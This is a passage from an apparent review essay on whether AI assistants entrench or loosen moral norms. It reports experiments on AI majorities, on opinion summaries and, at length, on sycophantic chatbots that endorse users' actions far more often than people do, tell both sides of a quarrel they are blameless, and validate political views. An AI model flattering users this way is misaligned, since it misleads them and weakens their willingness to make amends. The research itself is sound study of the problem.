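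The clearest difference was between what participants said aloud and what they then wrote on a private form. In the human-majority group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. People apparently went along with the human group in public and returned to their own view on paper. One participant who had heard the AI without reasons said in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

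Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with reasons had really changed people's minds. This is possible, but people had little motive to say one thing and write another when no crowd was listening. People also filled in the forms moments later, so the forms cannot show that any change lasted. No group heard reasons from a person, so the effect may have come from the reasons rather than anything special about AI.

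The interviews do fit Moscovici's idea that people first try to explain dissent away. Several participants who heard the AI's answers without reasons called it undertrained or soulless. Those who heard reasons tended to credit it with knowledge of ethics, and one thought it knew more about morality than he did.

### Several AIs, with and without a dissenter

People can consult several AI assistants as easily as one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 348 people made 50 predictions each, such as whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple prediction programs that were right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

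Agreement among the AIs reliably made people switch more often, but adding more AIs did not. The table gives the average share of cases in which people changed their answer to match the panel's majority.

| Prediction | All three AIs agree | One of three dissents | All five AIs agree | One of five dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% |
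| Wanting a second date | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% |

With five AIs, the drop after a single dissent was statistically clear for reoffending and dating but not for income. People also followed unanimous advice that was wrong. On the income task with three AIs, participants whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs gave a wrong answer, and 60% when one AI dissented. Unanimous advice raised people's confidence in their final answer, and disagreement usually lowered it.

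This resembles Asch's finding about unanimity, but part of it is sensible behaviour. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed. The AIs agreed more often on easy cases, where their majority was also more likely to be right, so a reasonable person would follow a unanimous panel more readily. Still, some participants described feeling pressure. One wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

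Moral questions may work differently because they often have no checkable answer. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues in which people treated AI agents as tools and did not take agreement among them as a sign that the agents were right. If people did take agreement that way on moral questions, they could mistake several assistants trained on similar data for independent sources when the assistants were closer to copies of one another. This would be the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model, but with several AIs instead of one.

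### Learning where other people stand

An assistant might also influence people by telling them what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such information, without any arguments, in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They used 135 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that judged the Christmas poster. Each of 2,159 people judged two disputes, saw a summary of the forum's opinion, and judged them again. The summary showed how the forum had split, how certain each side had sounded, or both. A control group sorted the disputes by topic instead.

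Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident in it. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group and 15.9% among people who saw how the forum had split. Among people who were not already fully confident, 25.9% of those who saw the split also became more confident, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

The split put much more pressure on people in the minority, who weakened in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for people in the majority. An assistant that accurately reported how opinion was divided would therefore unsettle dissenters more than the people they hoped to persuade. It would mainly help a reforming minority that was larger than people had assumed, as in Kuran's village, where everyone privately shared the same doubt.

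The minority's confidence seemed to matter as well. When people saw both the split and each side's certainty, majority members weakened their views in 11.7% of cases if the minority sounded more certain than their own side, and in 4.0% if it did not. This fits Moscovici's view that a confident minority can trouble a majority. But the certainty came from the original comments rather than random assignment, so the disputes in which the minority sounded more certain may have differed in other ways. People in the minority weakened their views about equally often whichever side was more certain. Everyone answered again straight away, so the study cannot show whether these shifts lasted.

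### Where an assistant would enter the process

An assistant tuned to majority views could act as an extra member of the majority, available at any time. This may matter most after an argument has ended. Suppose a man at an office barbecue tells a colleague that she is silly to refuse meat, but on the way home he is less sure. If minorities persuade people by leaving them privately unsettled, this is when she might change his mind. But if he asks an assistant and it replies that most people see nothing wrong with eating meat, he may stop thinking about it. None of these experiments followed anyone from an encounter with a dissenter to a conversation with an assistant, so this is a conjecture.

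AI could also encourage moral change, since the supposed AI in the Moscow experiment argued against accepted norms and still seemed to sway people. An assistant that explained why the colleague refuses meat might prolong the man's doubts, and unlike her, it could do so without making him feel judged. Designers have built AI tools to support minority members of groups, but some AI summaries underrepresent minority views, so the effect depends on what a particular system tells people.

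An assistant that did defend the majority might entrench its norms more deeply than neighbours do. The sudden revolutions Kuran describes depend on people who agree with the majority only in public. If an assistant's reasons also persuade people in private, those people will have no hidden doubts to reveal. The close match between spoken and written answers in the Moscow experiment fits this possibility, though one short session is weak evidence.

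### From the laboratory to reform movements

Moscovici began by asking how small groups change societies. Prislin counted 271 experiments and other empirical studies of minority influence published between 1960 and 2020, and concluded that the field had still not addressed that question. Most of the research measured how individuals reacted to a message, which is at best one step in social change.

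The participants were also usually strangers who had no need to reach agreement. Prislin notes that in groups that had to make a joint decision, minorities often won people over openly and on the point they were arguing. The pattern of mainly private and indirect influence may therefore be weaker among colleagues or relatives, who have to keep dealing with one another.

Dissenters in laboratory experiments have advantages that reformers lack. Two dissenters in a group of six make up a third of it, and the other four cannot leave the room or change the subject. The twelve founders of the British anti-slavery society had to find an audience, and Parliament abolished slavery 46 years after they began. An hour-long experiment leaves out what happens over such a period, as a movement recruits and loses members, adjusts its demands and organises boycotts while its opponents organise too.

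The AI studies also leave out the human dissenter. Venerina and colleagues set individuals against an AI, Tsuchiya and Baba had AIs disagree with one another, and Chen and colleagues showed people summaries of strangers' views. To test whether an assistant makes a persistent dissenter less persuasive, researchers would need to have groups meet repeatedly with the same dissenter and let only some groups consult an assistant between meetings.

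## Experiments on agreeable assistants and personal conflicts

For most people, moral friction comes less from campaigners than from relatives, friends and colleagues who object to their behaviour. People now take these quarrels to AI assistants. Experiments on what happens when the assistant agrees with the user provide the most direct evidence on whether AI removes moral friction.

### How often assistants take the user's side

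Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers tested them on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose posters the forum had blamed, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

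For the requests for advice, the researchers compared the models' answers with those from professional columnists and highly rated Reddit comments. Among answers that took a clear side, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for people. The models also sided with 51% of the posters whom the forum had blamed and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure, that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, the models' rate was more than twice the human one.

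Most answers took no clear side, and the calculation leaves them out. When they are included, the figures in Cheng and colleagues' appendix show that GPT-4o openly endorsed the user's action in 19% of its answers and openly criticised it in 2%. People endorsed it in 12% and criticised it in 19%. None of the 11 models criticised users in more than about 7% of its answers. The biggest difference was therefore that the models criticised users much less often than people did, as we would expect if the worry about friction is right. However, Reddit commenters and advice columnists may be blunter than most people's friends.

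The 51% figure is harder to interpret, because the poster had been judged wrong in every post in that set, so random verdicts would have sided with the poster about half the time. A better test gives a model the same quarrel twice, once from each side. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on newer models. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Through the developer interface, DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both sides that they were not at fault in 82% of quarrels. In DeepSeek's consumer app, the figure was 43%. The models had only two verdicts to choose from, and in some quarrels nobody is at fault, but that is very unlikely to explain a rate of 82%.

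DeepSeek was the exception on this test, as it was more agreeable through developer access than in its consumer app. Across the four models and four measures, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic. Most studies use developer access, so they may underestimate how much agreement the public gets.

Some of those measures count gentle wording as sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a model rewrite Reddit comments that blamed the poster so that they acknowledged the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. In an experiment with 200 people, participants generally thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the gentler version. An assistant could therefore look too agreeable on these measures when it was only being considerate. Tests that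 count verdicts, like Cheng and colleagues' main one, largely avoid this problem.

### What an agreeing reply does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes, including the Christmas quarrel. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, wrote a message to the other person, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, do something to improve matters or change something about themselves.

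GPT-4o's original answer to the Christmas poster served as the agreeing reply. For the critical reply, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite that answer using the arguments of the Reddit comment. The rewritten version called the poster inconsiderate for sharing the news in the sister-in-law's own home three weeks after her miscarriage, when the poster could have told their parents privately at a better time. It added that such insensitivity probably explained why the sister-in-law was not close to the poster's family. But the poster had written only that she was not close to her own relatives, so the model had misread the post and blamed the poster for a rift it did not describe.

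The agreeing reply let readers stop worrying, and the critical one gave them a good reason to apologise along with an unfair accusation. Nobody in these experiments read a reply that withheld judgement and, for example, asked the poster what the day had been like for the sister-in-law.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a quarrel of their own, such as one over leaving a sibling out of a small party, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much ratings after an agreeing reply differed from ratings after a critical one.

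| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with replies attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Live chat about the participant's own dispute | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

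The points are a better guide than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same answers in the live chat would have given an increase of about 33% in how much people felt they were in the right, instead of 25%. By either measure, the effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they had already partly made up their minds.

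An exploratory analysis suggests how agreement might have this effect. In the live chats, the agreeing assistant raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. The instructions barred both versions from suggesting actions, such as apologising, unless the user asked. An ordinary assistant might agree with someone and still advise them to call their sister, so the experiment may overstate the harm of everyday agreement.

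### Knowing that the adviser is an AI

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the replies were identical. Participants who thought a person had written it trusted the writer more and rated the advice more highly, but the source made no significant difference to how far they felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A warm, chatty style made no significant difference to these measures in the first experiment either, whereas the reply's verdict on the conflict did affect them.

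Explicit warnings did little more. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an agreeing chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and some of these banners added that this had harmed people's relationships. Both versions slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. The researchers suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A label can also describe a chatbot accurately without giving the user the missing criticism, such as what the other person in the conflict would say.

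### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation might have little effect on someone whose friends and relatives still speak their minds. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how agreeable AI affects those relationships. Its five experiments, with 3,075 people, mainly compared an agreeing version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side.

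The first experiment, with 228 participants, was about what people want from a conversation about a personal problem. Participants valued understanding and recognition more from someone close than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with either the agreeing AI or the neutral one. Those who talked to the agreeing AI felt better understood and more appreciated, but did not think they had received more useful information. So the agreeing AI was better than the neutral one at providing what people mainly look for in friends and family.

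In the third experiment, 592 people talked to one of the two versions and then thought about discussing the same problem with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the agreeing AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand. The difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had talked to the agreeing AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI made no difference. People who had talked to the agreeing AI also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations.

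The fourth experiment was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Three groups had 12 conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI respectively, and a fourth group used no AI. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement might do harm. People in the agreeing group were less satisfied with their social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also came closer to preferring the AI to friends and family for personal advice. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

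The difference in satisfaction is less than a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as only an exploratory measure. They did not survey the group without AI every week, so it is unclear whether agreement lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. Friction with others could also have changed even though the time spent with them did not. A man could have dinner with his sister as often as before but never bring up their quarrel, because he felt he had already talked it through with the AI.

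Despite Perry's concern for socially isolated people, the effects in the trial were no stronger among people with weaker social ties.

### Agreement compared with what?

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that people in the agreeing group became less satisfied because they had come to think worse of the people they quarrelled with. They tested this in another study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to an agreeing AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at considering the other person's perspective. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that one conversation clearly affected how people saw a conflict.

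The results may differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, for example by deciding that the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Chance is less likely to explain why the additional study didn't find a large effect. If it had two groups of equal size, it would usually have detected a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, and Cheng and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that feelings of being in the right differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in the live chats.

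The lack of a neutral condition probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, so either could have produced the difference. In the live chats, the averages were about 5.2 after agreement and 4.2 after criticism. If people would have given themselves 5.0 after a neutral conversation, agreement would account for only 0.2 of the difference and criticism for 0.8. If the neutral figure was 4.4, agreement would account for most of it. The researchers asked for ratings only after the conversation, so their results fit both possibilities.

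In the three-week trial, people who talked to the agreeing AI also felt more certain of their views than people who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. This supports the trial's first finding. Criticism seems to have made people less certain, while agreement had about the same effect as a neutral conversation.

Neutrality is hard to achieve, though. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. An ordinary assistant isn't neutral either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that an assistant with no special instructions validated users in 78% of its replies to social questions, compared with 50% for one instructed to be objective and 94% for two instructed to be sycophantic. Comparing an agreeing assistant with the ordinary one would therefore show a smaller difference than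 comparing it with the objective one.

Many researchers still use only two conditions. For example, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) tested the questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* mainly on chatbots that either flattered or challenged the user. Yu and Rau's *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) divides replies into five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to effusive. About 1,000 people read replies at these levels and perceived them in the intended order. An experiment using all five levels could show whether people become steadily less willing to apologise as replies become more supportive, or whether their willingness drops only once criticism disappears.

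The relevant comparison for a moral freeze depends on what the assistant replaces. If a woman would otherwise have discussed a quarrel with a friend who told her she had been unkind, Cheng and colleagues' comparison with criticism is about right, and the loss could be considerable. If she would otherwise have kept the quarrel to herself, she loses no criticism, and the better comparison is a neutral conversation or none at all.

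### From a quarrel to a moral view

Apologising is also different from changing a moral attitude. If the Christmas poster apologises, they probably believed all along that people should be gentle with someone who has just miscarried, and now accept that they weren't gentle themselves. If they refuse, they may hold the same belief and think they lived up to it. Cheng and colleagues measured how participants judged their own behaviour in a single dispute, and did not ask whether their views on public questions such as animals or punishment had changed.

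The standard for the critical replies in the imagined disputes also came from present opinion. In one of the four disputes, a 15-year-old girl lived with her father and her aunt, who had looked after her while her father worked, and visited her mother at weekends. At her birthday dinner, she told her cousins that "my mom" had bought her a phone. When her mother looked confused, the girl explained that she had meant her aunt, "the one who actually raised me." The top comment on Reddit was that the girl was in the wrong, and GPT-4o's answer was that she was not.

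The girl may well have been unkind, but the verdict also depends on how much a child owes a mother who did little of the raising, and attitudes to that could change. In this experiment, siding with the girl counted as sycophantic, although it may have supported the less conventional view of family. An assistant that always followed Reddit's verdict would have had a perfect score, but it would also have repeated prevailing norms, as Kenward and Sinclair feared machines would. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used paid crowdworkers' verdicts instead of Reddit's. That makes their standard a better guide to what Americans think now, but it does not show that the standard is right.

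Private quarrels can still affect public morality, because people often first hear a new moral demand from someone they know, as the man at the office barbecue did from the colleague who refused meat. She was challenging a convention, whereas in the four imagined disputes popular opinion favored the critic. The experiments therefore show that an assistant's agreement can protect people from criticism based on shared norms, but they did not test criticism of the norms themselves.

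The closest these studies came to measuring openness to moral change was a test of intellectual humility, a person's willingness to accept that they might be wrong. After three weeks, people who had talked to the agreeing AI scored almost exactly the same as those who had talked to the neutral one. If agreement made people less able to revise their views in general, the scores would probably have differed. But 12 conversations may be too few to change a habit of mind formed over decades, and someone can be humble in general and still never hear the objection that would change their view.

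## Experiments on agreeable assistants, opinions and choices

Unlike the Christmas poster and the poster's critics, people who disagree about abortion or gun control often disagree about the norms themselves, and many have held their view for years. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agreeable chatbots make people hold such views more firmly.

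### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments that Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the user's view in one group and to question it in another. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o when it had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

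*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04, while the challenging one made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. On a 100-point scale, 2.68 points is roughly the difference between rating one's support at 80 and at 83. The shift is small, but it came from a single short conversation. The researchers measured it straight afterwards, so it may have faded quickly.

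The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested which aspect of agreement affected people. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots offered facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. People who had talked to a validating chatbot ended up more extreme than people who had talked to a challenging one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

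Batista and Griffiths predicted this effect for users who do not notice that a chatbot is selecting its examples. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

The chatbot without instructions was the closest to an ordinary assistant, because companies do not tell their assistants to validate whatever users think about gun control. Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would also make attitudes more extreme. Iyer reports that it did not do so significantly, a result the researchers left out of their abstract. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes this as no effect of standard models, which is slightly too strong because, with roughly 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift much smaller than the validating chatbot's. Iyer infers that GPT-4o was not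 sycophantic without instructions, but that doesn't follow, because an assistant could agree with people without making their views more extreme.

### Choices after a conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann found such an assistant in their own experiment. They gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and shares, and how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each. Participants' answers could affect their pay in 24 of the 30.

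Eight of the decisions involved a moral or social trade-off. In one, participants decided how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, knowing there was a one-in-four chance that a coin flip had picked the winner. In another, they rated their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

Each decision went as follows:

1. Participants read the problem and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
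2. The researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the researchers also told the sycophantic one to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for about three minutes, starting with a message that stated their leaning.
4. Participants made their final choice and rated how certain they were of it.

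Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other. If agreement hardens views, the gap should be wider after a chat than without one.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two camps (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

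The ordinary chatbot took the user's side, giving 63% more arguments for it than against. Yet the gap between the two camps was 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, narrower than without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as without a chat, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

The ordinary chatbot drew people together in ten decisions, with effects that were at least marginally significant. It seemed to push people apart in only one, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and that result was borderline. The results for moral decisions did not differ significantly from the rest. The gap between the camps narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, so regular users were not more vulnerable to being pushed apart.

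The chatbot also seems to have been fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and about two-thirds gave less one-sided first replies.

The figure of 0.22 is probably too high, though. Three of the decisions offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. People who would have cooperated anyway cannot cooperate more, so even a conversation that merely confused people would bring the two camps closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the gap shrank by 0.13.

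Even the smaller figure would have surprised most researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the effect of a chatbot that was sycophantic on average. 82.3% of the experts predicted that it would push the camps apart. Only six predicted both that it would draw people together and that sycophancy would work against this. The survey counters the suspicion that Conlon and Schwardmann had chosen decisions in which everyone already thought flattery was harmless, though it cannot show what chatbots do to people.

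### Why an agreeable chatbot moved people towards the other side

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its agreeable tone. Suppose a woman leans towards keeping her money, and has thought of three reasons to keep it and none to give it away. The chatbot mentions those three reasons and two for giving it away. Most of its reasons support her view, but only the two for giving are new to her, so she may give more than she had planned.

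One of the moral decisions shows how this can happen. Three strangers each had $3 and secretly decided how much to put into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. Each dollar contributed therefore cost the contributor 60 cents but made the group 20 cents richer. One participant leaned towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting but added that the fund would shrink if everyone thought that way, and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been ungenerous in the past. The chatbot encouraged them to trust that experience, and they contributed nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann chose these two conversations as illustrations, so the amounts do not measure the effect.

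They offer two further reasons why agreeable advice might not harden views. People may discount a chatbot's praise, as they discount an advertisement's, and a little validation may make them more willing to listen. Participants in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* expected gently worded blame to have that second effect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment with chatbots from the user's own political side or the opposing one. Most people could tell whether the chatbot agreed with them, but the researchers suspect that its respectful tone made some disagreement seem milder than it was.

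Several results support the explanation that information mattered most. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. Across decisions, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor than flattery of how far the camps moved. Extra time to think cannot be the whole explanation, because people had the same amount of time with both chatbots and only the ordinary one narrowed the gap. If people had been rebelling against flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot would have narrowed the gap more.

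### How far the results really clash

Neither team found that an ordinary chatbot made people more extreme, and both found that its choice of facts or arguments mattered more than its praise. Their results differ for chatbots instructed to be agreeable. One team found that these made political attitudes more extreme than in the control group, while the other found that they did not push people's choices further apart than no chat did.

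The chatbots may not have been equally one-sided. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, each extra percentage point in the share of supporting arguments went with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. If that relationship stayed linear, a chatbot would start to push people apart once about 80% of its arguments supported their views, and one that gave no opposing arguments would widen the gap by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. This is an extrapolation, because neither of their chatbots was that one-sided on average. But a chatbot that had to validate someone's view on gun control may well have been that one-sided, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

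The subject matter probably explains some of the difference too. People had never seen most of Conlon and Schwardmann's puzzles before and had formed a leaning only a moment earlier, so one point they had overlooked could change their minds. A committed opponent of abortion has usually heard the main arguments on the other side many times. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

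Money may also matter, because people lose money when they give away an extra dollar but not when they rate their support for gun control at 90 instead of 80. To separate the effect of money from the effect of the topic, researchers could have people make choices with real money about contested issues, for instance by dividing a bonus between campaign groups on opposite sides.

Differences in the comparison groups explain less of this conflict in results than of the earlier one over personal quarrels, because neither team relied only on comparing agreement with criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann had a group that did not chat, and Rathje and colleagues had the group that talked about pets. But the finding about facts does rest on such a comparison, so facts that supported the user may have made views more extreme, or facts that opposed the user may have made them more moderate.

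The evidence suggests that a short conversation with an ordinary assistant does not usually harden people's views, but that it can if the assistant leaves out the other side. Personal memory might make an ordinary assistant more likely to harden views, since the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed more when they had a profile of the user. Neither experiment on opinions or choices tested an assistant that already knew a user's politics.

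### Whether convergence would slow moral change

If ordinary assistants bring people's views closer together, homogenization becomes a more serious concern than entrenchment. Homogenization is not in itself a freeze, since people are still changing their minds. Someone who meant to contribute almost nothing and then put in $1.61 had reconsidered because of a point about other people's interests. A society in which this often happened would keep revising its moral views until little disagreement remained.

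The gap between two camps can narrow without unusual views disappearing. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point question about whether eating meat is wrong, and three others score 6, 7 and 8. The camps average 3 and 7. If everyone moves half a point towards the middle, the averages become 3.5 and 6.5, and nobody is left at 2 or 8. The averages change by the same amount if only the two most moderate people move, one from 4 to 5.5 and the other from 6 to 4.5. Those two people have then changed sides, but the views at the edges are as common as before. Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure would be the same in both cases.

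If everyone did move towards the average, even a modest shift could greatly reduce the number of people with extreme attitudes. In a town of 10,000 people whose attitudes follow a bell curve, about 230 would be more than two standard deviations above the average. If assistants pulled everyone a fifth of the way towards the average, only about 60 would remain beyond that point, although the average would stay the same. Reforms tend to start with such people, as the cascade did in Kuran's village. There would also be fewer people to campaign for persecution.

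People with more extreme views may be harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed the most convinced, while some people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers based this on reading the conversations and offer it as a prediction for others to test. If it is right, assistants would do little to change committed dissenters' views and would mainly influence the moderates whom those dissenters need to win over.

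The effect on reform also depends on where people converge. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned towards the higher option moved down by 0.11 standard deviations and the others moved up by 0.10, so there was no general drift. But these are averages over 30 decisions, and a shift towards generosity in one could cancel a shift towards selfishness in another.

Some evidence suggests that the point of convergence lies close to existing arrangements. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. An adviser who cared only about the trade-off would have backed it equally often in both cases. Users may not follow these recommendations, but if they did, opinions on a proposed reform could converge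 while average support for it fell.

Financial Times data editor Burn-Murdoch takes a more favourable view of convergence in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape conversations about politics, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views that experts share. A critic in UnHerd called the analysis "at best, questionable" and objected to his description of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as centre-right. Even if Burn-Murdoch is right, expert opinion can differ from the status quo. Where experts are ahead of the public, as they may be on how much pain fish feel, an assistant that passed on their views could speed up moral change.

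Participants also became surer of their choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. This was partly justified, because their answers had improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but seems to have improved accuracy less, much as Batista and Griffiths would predict. Convergence and greater certainty together are more worrying for moral change than either alone, because a dissenter would face a majority that was both more united and more confident. The combination also resembles how people become locked in in Qiu and colleagues' model, although their simulated groups converged near one end of the scale, whereas these participants moved towards each other.

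A population that has gathered around a middle position can still change if the middle moves, and whether it moves depends on which considerations an assistant raises. The ordinary chatbot changed people's choices by reminding them of familiar points they had neglected, such as what happens to a shared fund when nobody contributes. An assistant trained on what the British had published by 1780 could have told users a lot about the value of the sugar trade and much less about what captives suffered on the ships. It might have drawn its users together around a view that left the captives out. Once Equiano and other abolitionists had published their case, such an assistant could have brought it to people who would never have gone to a meeting, provided that its makers had trained it on the new writing and it raised the subject unprompted.

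## Experiments in which AI changes moral views

Some philosophers want to build an "artificial moral advisor", an assistant that deliberately raises neglected considerations. Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around Britain arguing against the slave trade, whereas a chatbot could make a case to millions of people in a day, answer each person's objections, and stay calm when they got angry.

### Machines that give moral advice

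Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, list the failings that an AI advisor might help people overcome. People overlook relevant facts, let gut reactions decide, and fail to do what they think is right. For example, they may give to a charity at home because its cause moves them, when the money would do more good elsewhere.

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an advisor that would apply a user's own values more consistently than the user could. Suppose a woman has told it that she minds animals suffering and cannot spend more on food, and then asks whether she should eat meat. The advisor compares how farms treat their animals and what their products cost, and perhaps tells her to give up supermarket chicken but not eggs from a particular farm. A man who had told it that animals don't matter would get a different answer.

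In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would mainly ask questions. It might ask the same woman why she would never hurt a dog but eats pigs. If she answers that dogs are more intelligent, it could tell her what researchers know about pigs' intelligence, and then ask whether intelligence is what makes pain matter. She might give up meat, or conclude that killing animals is acceptable but factory farming is not.

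The first design would probably make people live up to their values without leading them to question those values. It might close the gap between what Europeans say about the environment and what they do, without changing what they say. The Socratic design could change the values themselves, and Landes and colleagues prefer it for a related reason. They distinguish deferring to someone from being inspired by them. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points out of the window, she can see the rain for herself. People who only defer to an advisor may lose the skill of moral judgement, much as drivers who rely on GPS get worse at finding their way.

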